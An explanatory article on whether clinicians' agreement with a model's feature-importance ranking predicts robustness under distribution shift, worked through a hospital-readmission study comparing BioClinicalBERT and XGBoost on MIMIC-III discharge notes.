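# Expert agreement on feature importance as a proxy for model robustness

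## What is compared when a model's feature importance is set against an expert's?

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will later have an event such as a stroke or a return to hospital. Developers judge these models mainly by how well they predict for patients outside the training data. Because two models can do about equally well on that test while relying on quite different information, some researchers have proposed also measuring expert agreement, which is how closely the ranking of inputs by their importance to the model matches clinicians' ranking of how much those inputs ought to matter. These researchers treat poor agreement as a warning that the model has picked up accidental patterns in its training data and will predict badly elsewhere.

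In hospital readmission prediction, for example, a model reads a discharge note, a doctor's summary of the patient's stay, and outputs the probability that the patient will be back within 30 days. *Language Model Classifier Aligns Better with Physician Word Sensitivity than XGBoost* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposed agreement with experts on feature importance as a proxy for robustness in this task, using 49 words that three clinicians had scored for significance.

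### Features and importance scores

A feature is a single input to a model. For a model that reads discharge notes, the features are words, or pieces of words, since many language models split rare words. A model that works from hospital records might instead use age, diagnoses and laboratory values. Feature importance is a number that measures how much the model's output depends on one feature, and an attribution method assigns such a number to every feature.

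A feature's importance can refer to one prediction or to a whole dataset, and the two can differ. Cao and colleagues give the example of "alcohol", which may weigh heavily in the prediction for one depressed patient but matter little across all notes, partly because some notes mention only rubbing alcohol, a sign of good hygiene. *Dynamically Extracting Outcome-Specific Problem Lists from Clinical Notes with Guided Multi-Headed Attention* (2020) summarises a survey in which clinicians asked for importance both over all patients and for the patient in front of them, so that they could compare the model's decision with their own judgement. Expert agreement usually concerns importance across the dataset, because clinicians who rank a list of words do so without a particular patient in mind.

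The most direct way to score a word is to delete or replace it, run the model again and record how far the predicted probability moves. A model of who needs hospital care should change its output a lot if "the patient has stroke" becomes "the patient has flu", but hardly at all if "has" becomes "got". Cao and colleagues averaged the size of the change over many notes and several replacement words to get a sensitivity score.

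Gradient methods measure the rate at which a model's output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount, called the gradient. For text, the inputs are the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Integrated gradients, a widely used variant, adds up these rates along a path from a neutral baseline, such as a blank text, to the actual note. *A Multimodal Transformer* (2022), a study of deaths in hospital, scored words this way and had a clinician review them. "Agitation" made medical sense as a possible sign of delirium, but "care" occurred in several different contexts.

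Attention weights are numbers inside many language models that set how much each word contributes when the model computes its representation of another word. The model produces them with every prediction, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation. *ClinicalBERT* (2019), which introduced a language model for predicting hospital readmission, proposed displaying them to show which parts of a note are relevant to a prediction, though researchers dispute whether they show this reliably.

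Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added to the input. Suppose a model outputs 5% when a note contains neither "heart" nor "failure", 7% with "heart" alone, 9% with "failure" alone and 21% with both. "Heart" adds 2 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 7 points. "Failure" adds 4 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its value is 9. The two values add up to 16 points, the full rise from 5% to 21%.

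Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for a discharge note because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features, beyond which software has to approximate. Their survey also describes SAGE, a dataset-wide version that divides up a model's predictive performance rather than a single output. They conclude that every method of this kind rests on assumptions, for instance about what it means for a feature to be "absent". An importance ranking is therefore always relative to a method, and a different method may order the same words differently.

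### Comparing two rankings

A clinician's score from 1 to 5 and a change in predicted probability are on different scales. Two models may also spread their probabilities over different ranges, which makes the raw changes hard to compare even between models. Ranking the same words by importance, once for the model and once for the clinicians, avoids both problems. The two rankings can then be compared using the Spearman rank correlation, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no tendency either way) to +1 (the same order).

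Five words from the readmission study illustrate the arithmetic, though they are far too few to judge a model by. The clinicians ranked "chemotherapy" first, then "tumor" and "dementia" tied, then "blood", then "mother". *Evaluation of Gene Association Methods for Coexpression Network Construction* sets out the usual convention for ties, which gives each tied item the average of the places it shares. "Tumor" and "dementia" share places 2 and 3, so each gets a rank of 2.5. One of the study's two models, a language model, ranked the words in the order "dementia", "chemotherapy", "tumor", "mother", "blood". The average rank among five items is always 3, and the table gives each rank's distance from that average.

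| Word | Clinicians' rank | Model's rank | Clinicians' rank − 3 | Model's rank − 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chemotherapy | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| tumor | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| dementia | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| blood | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| mother | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The products add up to 7, and the squared distances add up to 9.5 for the clinicians and 10 for the model. The correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of 9.5 × 10, which is 7 / 9.75, or about 0.72. The other model in the study, which uses word counts, ordered the words blood, dementia, chemotherapy, mother, tumor. Its products add up to −0.5 and its correlation with the clinicians is about −0.05, so there is practically no agreement on these five words.

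Many textbooks give a shorter formula for Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1)), where D is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. It is exact only when there are no ties. For the language model, which has one tied pair, it gives 0.725 instead of 0.718. That error is trivial, but it can grow when clinicians score dozens of words on a five-point scale and many words tie. The coefficient also gives every position in the list equal weight, so swapping the two most important words reduces agreement as much as swapping the two least important.

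### Predictive performance and distribution shift

The usual measure of how well a readmission model predicts is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who was readmitted above a random patient who was not. If a model predicts 40% and 15% for two readmitted patients, and 30%, 10% and 5% for three others, there are six pairs of a readmitted patient and another patient. The model orders five of them correctly, missing only the pair of 15% and 30%, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A model that cannot tell the groups apart scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

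The AUROC depends only on the order of a model's predictions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though the model would then describe patients at extreme risk as safe. The AUROC also doesn't show which words produced the order, and expert agreement is meant to fill that gap.

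The source of the test patients matters a great deal. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish internal validation, which uses data from the same population as the training data, from external validation, which uses patients from another place, period or setting. Machine-learning researchers use the term out-of-distribution (OOD) performance for a model's performance on data from a different source or population. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, write this as P_S(X,Y) ≠ P_T(X,Y), which means that the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y differs between source S and target T. In the running case, X is the note and Y is whether the patient returned.

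*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) names two of the several forms such a shift can take. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, for example because the new hospital treats older patients, but the same note still implies the same risk. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the notes of patients who return look the same as before.

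The relation between a particular input and the outcome can also change. A spurious cue is an input that predicts the label in the training data through a link that need not hold elsewhere. Imagine that the heart ward of one hospital uses a note template containing the phrase "care plan reviewed", and that heart patients are readmitted more often than others. A model can predict readmission better there by relying on the phrase. At a hospital where every ward uses the template, the phrase does not help prediction. *GRIT* (2025), a paper on training models to withstand such changes, divides the input into a stable part, whose relation to the label stays fixed, and an unstable part, whose relation to the label and to the stable part may change. Its bound on the resulting harm separates the size of the change from how strongly the model responds to the unstable part. The strength of that response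 is a property of the model alone, and an importance score would ideally measure it.

### Two meanings of "robust"

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) identified eight concepts of robustness in 274 publications, including tolerance of missing data and of wrong labels. The claim about expert agreement falls under the concept called "external data and domain shift". Within that concept, writers often conflate two meanings of robustness, a small shift gap (little change in performance between the original test data and the new data) and high performance on the new data.

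The fall in a model's accuracy on new data and its accuracy on that data can favour different models. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and another whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.76. They call the first more robust because its accuracy falls less, although it is slightly less accurate on the new data. That usage is reasonable for studying how shift affects models, but a hospital with patients like those in the new data would want the second model.

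The shift gap alone can make a bad model look good. A readmission model that gave every patient the same probability would have an AUROC of 0.5 everywhere and a gap of zero. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case from tests of systems that predict the movements of road users. One test included a deliberately naive predictor with no access to the map or to other traffic. Its error in the predicted end position grew by 12%, from 11.4 to 12.8 metres, while the error of Wayformer, a far better system, grew by 21%, from 2.4 to 2.9 metres. The paper therefore reports quality and stability as separate scores.

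A large gap is ambiguous too, because the new data may be harder. Calderon and colleagues describe a model that scores 90 in its original domain and 75 in a new one. If a model trained on the new domain would score 80 there, then 10 of the 15 lost points reflect harder data and 5 reflect the first model's failure to transfer. Across more than 14,000 shifts between domains of text, they found that harder data could often explain a large drop. A fall in a readmission model's AUROC at a second hospital is therefore weak evidence that it relies on spurious cues until one knows how well any model can do there.

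A third meaning of robustness is resistance to adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately alters an input to change the model's output, for instance by substituting medical terms in a note. That meaning is not at issue here, and a model can fail at a new hospital even if nobody has altered its inputs.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An importance ranking is a kind of explanation, and explanations can be judged separately on plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing explanations with rationales, the parts of an input that a person has marked as the reason for a label.

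Plausibility and faithfulness can each occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility alone is a system with an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to produce similar ones. The text reads well, but nothing ties it to how the model reached its decision. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives an example of the reverse. Wang and Wang took a simple classifier of handwritten digits, whose workings can be read off its weights, and changed it so that the top left pixel, normally blank background, contributed most to the score of every digit. All the scores rose by the same amount, so the predictions stayed the same and accuracy remained at 79.51%. The explanation was still faithful, but the classifier went from 100% to 0% on a test of whether the most important pixel lies within the area of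 the digit.

Expert agreement appears to measure plausibility, or whether the model's feature ranking looks right to clinicians. When a readmission model's ranking puts "blood" above "tumor" and the clinicians object, the model may depend more on "blood", or the attribution method may have measured that dependence incorrectly. The correlation between the model's ranking and the clinicians' is equally low in both cases, and only a separate test of the attribution's faithfulness to the model can distinguish them.

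## Why would a model that leans on spurious words disagree with clinicians?

Interest in expert agreement arose because test scores can miss important differences between models. When developers train a model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the initial weights), the resulting models get nearly equal test scores but can behave very differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) traced this to underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score do not determine which of many equally good models training produces.

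One experiment used 100 language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but their scores varied far more on stress tests, which use examples built to defeat known shortcuts. A model's rank on the standard test only weakly predicted its rank on a stress test. The Spearman correlation was 0.07 for a test on misleading word overlap and 0.43 for the most predictable test, which added spelling errors.

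D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients. The models had similar test scores, but when the researchers shifted the time of day in the test records and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in their random seed changed their risk estimates by very different amounts. The timing of a blood test partly reflects ward routine, which may differ at another hospital.

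Small test sets add to the difficulty. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compared sets of 50 medical models whose measured accuracy differed by up to 16%. Statistical tests found no evidence of a real difference for almost all of them, and the models that did well on the validation data often did worse on the test data.

Test scores are still informative in many settings. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports image experiments in which accuracy on the original data and on new data rose together, except when many training labels were wrong and the models fitted those errors. But when several models tie, a developer needs another way to choose. D'Amour and colleagues recommended adding criteria that draw on knowledge of the application, as expert agreement does, and named explanations as a promising source.

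### The argument in four premises

Cao and colleagues state the idea briefly: a classifier that conforms to clinicians is "less likely to have learned spurious correlations", although a mismatch could also reflect something clinicians have overlooked. Getting from a poor match to a prediction of failure takes four premises:

1. The importance score shows what the model relies on.
2. The clinicians' ranking tracks links between words and outcomes that hold across hospitals.
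3. Spurious words are words that clinicians rank low.
4. The links behind those words will change where the model is used.

If all four conditions hold and a model relies on the template phrase "care plan reviewed", the phrase gets a high importance score but clinicians rank it near the bottom, so the correlation between the two rankings drops. The model then performs worse at a hospital where the phrase is unrelated to readmission.

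Word importance scores can miss a model's reliance on spurious cues. If a whole phrase drives a prediction, replacing "reviewed" may barely change the probability because "care plan" is still in the note. Each word then scores low even though the model depends heavily on the phrase. Scores for individual words can also miss cues that are not words. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) lists separators, section headers and discharge formatting among the artefacts that a model of clinical notes can exploit. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) describes another cue, the caregiver's writing style. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so style predicts the condition until the model is used at a hospital with different staff. Clinicians' rankings of medical words do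 not cover writing style.

The agreement score also describes only one trained model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. It cites work in which a feature's attribution was positive in one model and negative in another, though the models were nearly equally accurate. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reviews methods that therefore report a feature's importance as a range across the set. A hospital that retrains its readmission model would have to measure agreement again.

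Studies give mixed answers on whether the predictors clinicians accept have the same effects across hospitals. In patients hospitalised with heart failure, *Validation of prediction models* found that the effects of the predictors hardly varied between centres or over time. But *International validation of a pre-transplant risk assessment tool for graft survival*, a study of children with kidney transplants, re-estimated a model's coefficients in other countries and got significantly different values. People may also record the same predictor differently, and *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* found that such differences substantially influenced performance. In notes, the equivalent would be one hospital writing "dementia" only after a formal diagnosis and another writing it whenever an elderly patient seems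 confused.

Clinicians would surely rank some spurious words low. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked a language model whether patients had each of 16 diseases for which gender has no diagnostic value. Changing one gender word altered the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. Clinicians would rank that word near the bottom for these diagnoses, so comparing their ranking with the model's could reveal that the model relies on it.

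Other spurious cues look medically sensible. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) examined whether language models infer drug use from mentions of alcohol or smoking, and Sakib and colleagues cite it as evidence that the models do. A clinician might well rank "alcohol" as relevant to drug use. A model that treats every drinker as a drug user could agree with that ranking and still misclassify patients who drink but don't use drugs.

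Part of the reason is that "spurious" has several meanings. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) classified 287 papers by why they considered a correlation spurious. In 44% the objection was that it does not generalise, in 18% that a person would not use it, and only 4% used a causal definition (a paper could fall into more than one group). Using expert agreement as a proxy for robustness treats the second objection as evidence for the first. Bell and Wang give an example where only the second applies. The brightness of the night does not cause the tides, but both follow the phase of the moon, so brightness could predict tides fairly well for as long as the moon is there.

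### Irrelevant words and necessary words

We can treat disagreement as a warning only if we also assume the reverse of the third premise, that the words clinicians rank low are mostly spurious. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives good reason to doubt this. It distinguishes two kinds of words that researchers had been calling spurious.

Some spurious words are irrelevant to the label. A famous director's name may go with positive film reviews in the training data, but replacing the name does not change whether a review is positive. Other spurious words are necessary for the label but not sufficient. For example, "The differential will not grow" needs the word "not" to contradict "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", but "not" does not produce a contradiction wherever it appears.

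Joshi and colleagues make the distinction exact with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Write Y(X = x) for the label that an example would have if feature X were set to x and the rest of the text stayed the same. For a given surrounding text, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are:

PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

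The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that, in examples with both the word and the label, replacing the word with another would change the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that, in examples with neither, inserting the word would produce the label. Both are averaged over texts. The director's name has a low PN and a low PS, while "not" has a high PN and a low PS. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as 1 − PS, and acknowledge that on a strict reading this makes nearly every word spurious, since context can alter any word's effect.

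They also tested the effect of removing each kind of feature from a model's internal representation. The irrelevant feature was a double exclamation mark planted in one dataset, and the necessary feature was the word overlap between two sentences. Removing the exclamation mark hardly affected accuracy. Removing word overlap caused a large drop on the examples where overlap is misleading, because the model needs that feature in combination with others to get them right.

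Discharge notes contain many words whose importance is clear only in context. In "no evidence of metastasis", a model ought to respond strongly when "clear" replaces "no", but clinicians who see "no" on a bare list could reasonably score it as trivial. *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (2024) makes the same point about language in general, arguing that many words predict a label robustly given the whole context and look spurious only when considered alone. The model is right to depend on such a word, so a low expert rank for it doesn't prove anything about the model.

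Replacing a word also tests for only one of two possible faults. If the word is irrelevant, any change in the prediction is an error. Replacing a necessary word should change the prediction, but the model may still be wrong to predict the same label whenever that word appears. Testing for this second fault requires keeping the word and varying the text around it, which brings its own problems. One model that Joshi and colleagues tested scored 56.2% on specially written sentence pairs with misleading overlap, but 93.6% on such pairs from the ordinary dataset. The special pairs also required grammar that was rare in training, so overlap alone may not explain the low score.

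The definitions are harder to apply to readmission than to sentence pairs. Deleting "not" changes the correct label of a pair, but editing a discharge note does not change whether the patient is readmitted. For readmission, we have to imagine changing the condition that the word describes.

### Will the link change? An example with two cues

Suppose that half of all patients return and that two models predict yes or no for each patient. One model uses only cue A, a word that clinicians endorse and that matches the outcome 70% of the time at every hospital. The other uses only cue B, a template phrase that matches the outcome 80% of the time at the training hospital.

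| | Model using A | Model using B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the training hospital | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy elsewhere if B matches 50% of the time | 70% | 50% |
| Accuracy elsewhere if B matches 75% of the time | 70% | 75% |

If B falls to 50%, the model using it loses 30 points and the warning was right. If B falls only to 75%, that model still has the larger shift gap, 5 points against none, but it is more accurate than the model using A, which agrees with clinicians. The two models are equally accurate if B falls to 70%. Each model's importance ranking is the same whether B falls to 50% or 75%, so a hospital cannot use expert agreement to tell which case it faces. If these are the only two possibilities, the model using A has the higher expected accuracy when the chance of a fall to 50% is more than one in five.

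Ordinary training would favour B here. If the cues err independently, a model that sees both does best by following B whenever they conflict, so it also reaches 80%. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this situation from underspecification, because the best test score requires the spurious cue. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Choosing the model that agrees with clinicians doesn't lower the original test score when the models are tied, but choosing A over B lowers accuracy at the training hospital by 10 points in return for protection elsewhere.

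Feder and colleagues assume that the link between writing style and diagnosis may change arbitrarily between hospitals, while the relation between a note's medical content and the diagnosis stays the same. Under this assumption, they prove that the best classifier using only medical content has the highest worst-case accuracy and is equally accurate at every hospital. A model that also uses style may still do better at a particular hospital.

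Experiments that reverse a cue come close to that worst case. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training, and this relation was reversed in testing. An ordinarily trained model's accuracy fell to 14%, while that of a model that used only shape stayed near 85%. Less drastic changes are less worrying. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial cues to clinical data and found that methods for learning stable relations significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the spurious correlation was extreme.

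*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that a near-best model stays near-best under very small covariate shifts. A model within ε/2 of the best stays within ε of the new best if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at most ε²/8. With ε at 4 percentage points, a model 2 points short of the best would end up at most 4 points short. By a standard inequality, a shift this small can't change the frequency of any event by more than ε/4, here 1 point. A template phrase that appears in one ward's notes at the first hospital and in every ward's notes at the second would far exceed that limit.

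Real template cues lie between these extremes, and there is little evidence on where. Mu and Chen trained models to predict death within 30 days of discharge while suppressing internal features that a language model had labelled as formatting or de-identification artefacts. AUROC rose in five of the eight configurations in their main results. But all the notes came from one institution, so the experiment could not show whether the links between these artefacts and death change at other institutions. Mu and Chen also warn that such artefacts may carry valid clinical information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about scanner and hospital variables, which can reflect disease severity and referral routes as well as technical accidents. Forcing a model to ignore these variables may remove a shortcut, legitimate information, or both.

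Whether a cue will fail therefore depends on where the model is used. Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely specify which new settings a model should generalise to, and that every correlation would count as spurious if the model had to generalise to all conceivable settings. To predict whether the template phrase will fail at the second hospital, asking which templates its wards use would be more informative than asking clinicians how much the phrase ought to matter.

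### Why agreement does not imply robustness

The converse claim, that a model which agrees with clinicians will hold up on new data, needs further assumptions, including that the ranked list covers everything important the model uses. A model could rank 49 medical words exactly as clinicians do, giving a correlation of 1, and still base its predictions mostly on formatting.

The model would also have to use the endorsed words properly. A sensitivity score ignores the direction of a change in probability, so a model that lowered a patient's predicted risk in response to "dementia" could get the same score as one that raised it. A high score for "metastasis" does not show that the model accounts for a "no" earlier in the sentence.

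A model can use stable predictors correctly and still misjudge the overall level of risk. In the heart failure study, the predictors had nearly constant effects, but the underlying probability of the outcome varied substantially between centres and periods. Under these conditions, a model can keep its AUROC while overestimating risk at one hospital and underestimating it at another.

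## What did the hospital readmission study measure, and what does it show?

Cao and colleagues trained two readmission models on the same notes, measured how strongly each responded to 49 words, and compared the two word rankings with one from clinicians. They then ran both models on notes from a second hospital system. The model that agreed better with clinicians also predicted better there, as expected if expert agreement indicates robustness. But the study's tables are also consistent with several other explanations.

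### The notes and the two models

The training notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from patients admitted to the critical care units of one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). Cao and colleagues took 52,725 discharge notes and labelled a note positive if the patient's next recorded admission began within 30 days, which happened in 6% of cases. They trained on 70% of the notes, tuned on 15% and tested on 15%, about 7,900 notes.

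One model used word counts. It weighted each word in a note by tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which is the number of times the word occurs in the note multiplied by log(N/d), where N is the number of notes in the collection and d is the number that contain the word. The weight is zero for a word that appears in every note and large for a rare word that appears several times in one note. XGBoost, a standard program for such data, then built a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The model has no information about word order, so "increase" counts the same whether a fever or a dose of medicine increased.

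The other model was BioClinicalBERT, a language model already trained to fill in missing words in biomedical abstracts and MIMIC-III notes. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) to predict readmission, giving extra weight to errors on the rare positive cases.

XGBoost scored slightly higher than BioClinicalBERT on the Boston test notes. Over five training runs with different random seeds, its AUROC averaged 0.7150 (standard deviation 0.0013), compared with 0.6995 (standard deviation 0.0036) for BioClinicalBERT. These deviations cover only the variation between runs, not the uncertainty from the limited number of test patients. The test set had about 475 readmissions, so by a standard approximation each AUROC has an error of about 0.014, and the models were practically tied.

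### How the sensitivity score works

To score a word u, Cao and colleagues took the test notes containing it, replaced its first occurrence with another word and recorded the absolute change in the predicted probability. They repeated this with 15 replacements and averaged over replacements and notes:

S(u) = (1/l) Σⱼ (1/m) Σᵢ |f(xⱼ) − f(gᵢ(xⱼ))|

Here f(xⱼ) is the model's probability for note xⱼ, gᵢ(xⱼ) is the same note after the i-th replacement, m is the number of replacements and l is the number of notes. Suppose a model gives a note a 30% probability of readmission, and after each of three replacements for "dementia" the probability is 26%, 31% and 30%. The absolute changes are 4, 1 and 0 percentage points, which average 1.7 points. If the average for a second note is 0.3 points, the word's score over the two notes is 1 point, or 0.01.

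The 15 replacements came in three groups of five:

- Uniform replacements were random entries from BioClinicalBERT's vocabulary.
- One-gram replacements were the most frequent words in the notes that contained the target word.
- Context replacements were the words that BioClinicalBERT, before fine-tuning, considered most likely in that position.

Random words can produce sentences unlike anything in the training data, and Cao and colleagues added the other two groups to limit this.

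They replaced only the first occurrence because replacing every occurrence, as in an earlier version of the score, tended to give frequent words higher scores. In that version, the correlation between a word's frequency and its rank number was about −0.6 for both models. For the word-count model, this happens because replacing n copies of a word removes n times its weight and adds n times the weight of its substitute, so the total change in the input is proportional to n.

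Replacing only one copy of a word has the opposite drawback, because the remaining copies can keep the prediction from changing. The abbreviation "mg" occurs 58,910 times in the test notes, or about seven times per note. When every copy was replaced, BioClinicalBERT's score for "mg" was 0.0275, the second highest of the 13 words in that test. When one copy was replaced, "mg" ranked between "blood" and "labor", which implies a score between 0.0039 and 0.0050. Clinicians put "mg" in their lowest group, so replacing only one copy made the model appear closer to their judgment of this word.

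The score adapts a method for detecting bias. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, swapped the names of famous people in online comments and measured the change in a model's output. One model rated "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90 for toxicity and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. They needed no expert ranking because they assumed that a name should usually make no difference. Their main score for a single name kept the sign of the change, so it showed whether the name raised or lowered the toxicity rating. In the "dementia" example above, the signed changes of −4, +1 and 0 average −1 point, which would show that the word tends to raise the predicted risk. Cao and colleagues dropped the sign, so their score can't show whether a word raises or lowers the predicted risk.

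### Agreement with the three clinicians

Cao and colleagues chose the 49 words by hand with professional advice. Ranking the words by the three clinicians' average scores gives only ten distinct levels, with ten words tied at the lowest. The Spearman correlation with this ranking was 0.5754 for BioClinicalBERT and 0.1259 for XGBoost.

The published ranks reproduce both figures if tied words share their average rank. The shorter formula printed in the study would give 0.580 and 0.135. The table below lists some of the more telling words, with ties averaged.

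| Word | Clinicians | BioClinicalBERT | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| chemotherapy | 1 | 15 | 25 |
| dementia | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| tumor | 4 | 19 | 40 |
| pancreatic | 9 | 4 | 35 |
| anticoagulation | 9 | 36 | 36 |
| diabetes | 14 | 39 | 24 |
| expired | 18 | 21 | 1 |
| blood | 28.5 | 34 | 9 |
| increase | 35.5 | 48 | 4 |
| female | 35.5 | 18 | 44 |
| mg | 44.5 | 42 | 11 |

The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 49 words. Approximate 95% intervals run from 0.35 to 0.74 for BioClinicalBERT and from −0.16 to 0.39 for XGBoost. The intervals overlap slightly, but the difference is nearly three standard errors in a test that accounts for both models being compared with the same clinicians. The gap is probably real for words like these, but it may not extend to the rest of the vocabulary, because the 49 words are not a random sample. For example, "cancer" had BioClinicalBERT's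 highest score in the test that replaced every occurrence of a word, but it is not among the 49.

Most of BioClinicalBERT's agreement with the clinicians comes from ranking medical terms above general ones. On average, it ranked the clinicians' top 25 words 18th and the other 24 words 32nd. XGBoost barely separated the two groups, with average ranks of 24th and 26th. Neither model followed the clinicians' order among the lower 24 words, where the correlations were 0.16 for BioClinicalBERT and 0.10 for XGBoost.

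Cao and colleagues concluded that XGBoost may rely on spurious features, citing its neglect of "tumor", "pancreatic" and "dementia" and the weight it gives to "increase", "prescribed" and "blood". "Dementia" is a poor example, since XGBoost ranked it 16th of 49. The language model, BioClinicalBERT, also ranked some words oddly. It put "diabetes" 39th and "allergies" 12th, although clinicians considered diabetes much more important. It also ranked "female" 18th, while XGBoost ranked it 44th, closer to the clinicians' view. If a high rank for a word that clinicians consider minor is a sign of spurious reliance, BioClinicalBERT shows such signs too, though fewer than XGBoost.

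Imprecise measurement may also partly explain XGBoost's low correlation. Cao and colleagues published its scores for 11 words under the method that replaces one occurrence, and only "fall" changed the predicted probability by more than 0.05 percentage points on average. "Blood", ranked 9th of the 49 words, changed it by 0.048 points, and "mother", ranked 31st, by 0.025 points. The 23 words from 9th to 31st place therefore differ by at most about 0.02 points, and a different draw of random replacements could well reorder them. The study gives no margin of error for the scores.

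Depending on how those 23 words were ordered, XGBoost's correlation with the clinicians could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.35, which makes 0.1259 a very uncertain estimate of their agreement. But even the highest of these values is well below BioClinicalBERT's, so noise in the middle of the ranking cannot explain the whole difference.

In the November 2022 version of the study, a separate table for the method that replaces every occurrence appears to contain a copying error. Ten of its 13 XGBoost scores are identical to BioClinicalBERT's to six decimal places, and the scores do not match the ranks printed next to them. For example, "heparin" ranks 3rd with a score of 0.0006, while "cancer" ranks 7th with 0.0339. The correlations with clinicians use the other method, so they do not depend on this table.

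The clinicians' scores have no margin of error either. Cao and colleagues report only the average of the three clinicians' scores, so it is unclear whether the three largely agreed or differed widely. Three other clinicians might have produced a different order, and clinicians are far from perfect at predicting which patients will return.

### Is "expired" a spurious word?

XGBoost's top-ranked word was "expired". *Beyond Frameworks* (2025) explains that in MIMIC-III a discharge disposition of "expired" means the patient died during the hospital stay. These patients cannot be readmitted, so if their notes were in the training data, a model could safely predict "not readmitted" whenever the word appeared.

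The data very probably included notes from patients who died in hospital. *ClinicalBERT* used the same database but removed newborns and stays that ended in death, since death precludes readmission. That left 45,321 admissions. Cao and colleagues' labelling rule gives a negative label to every stay without a later admission, and leaves out only stays too close to the end of the records to have a full month of follow-up. Their dataset has 52,725 notes, too many for them to have plausibly removed both newborns and deaths.

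Word counts also suggest that the data include patients who died in hospital. Johnson and colleagues report in-hospital mortality of 11.5% for adults in MIMIC-III, and "expired" has a frequency of 1,234 in a test set of about 7,900 notes. Some of these mentions may concern relatives, but so many would be surprising if patients who died had been excluded. Discharge summaries record deaths in their text, which is why *Three-level Hierarchical Transformer Networks for Long-sequence and Multiple Clinical Documents Classification* (2021) excluded the summaries from a study of in-hospital death.

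If "expired" records the patient's death, it correctly predicts that the patient will not be readmitted, so it is not a spurious cue in the usual sense. But the prediction is useless, since nobody needs a readmission forecast for a patient who has died, and it inflates the test score. Suppose a tenth of the patients who were not readmitted had died, and a model assigns all of them a lower risk than everyone else. Every comparison between a dead patient and a readmitted one is then correct. An overall AUROC of 0.715 would equal 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × A, where A is the AUROC among patients who left alive, so A would be only 0.683. The fault lies in including patients who died, and it will raise the score of any model that uses the information in the notes well.

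Expert agreement did not reveal this fault. The clinicians placed "expired" in a group tied for 16th to 20th, so XGBoost slightly raised its correlation with them by ranking the word first. Without "expired", the correlation falls from 0.126 to 0.112. Someone reading XGBoost's ranking would notice the word at the top and question it, but the correlation combines all 49 words into a single number, which hides the word's rank.

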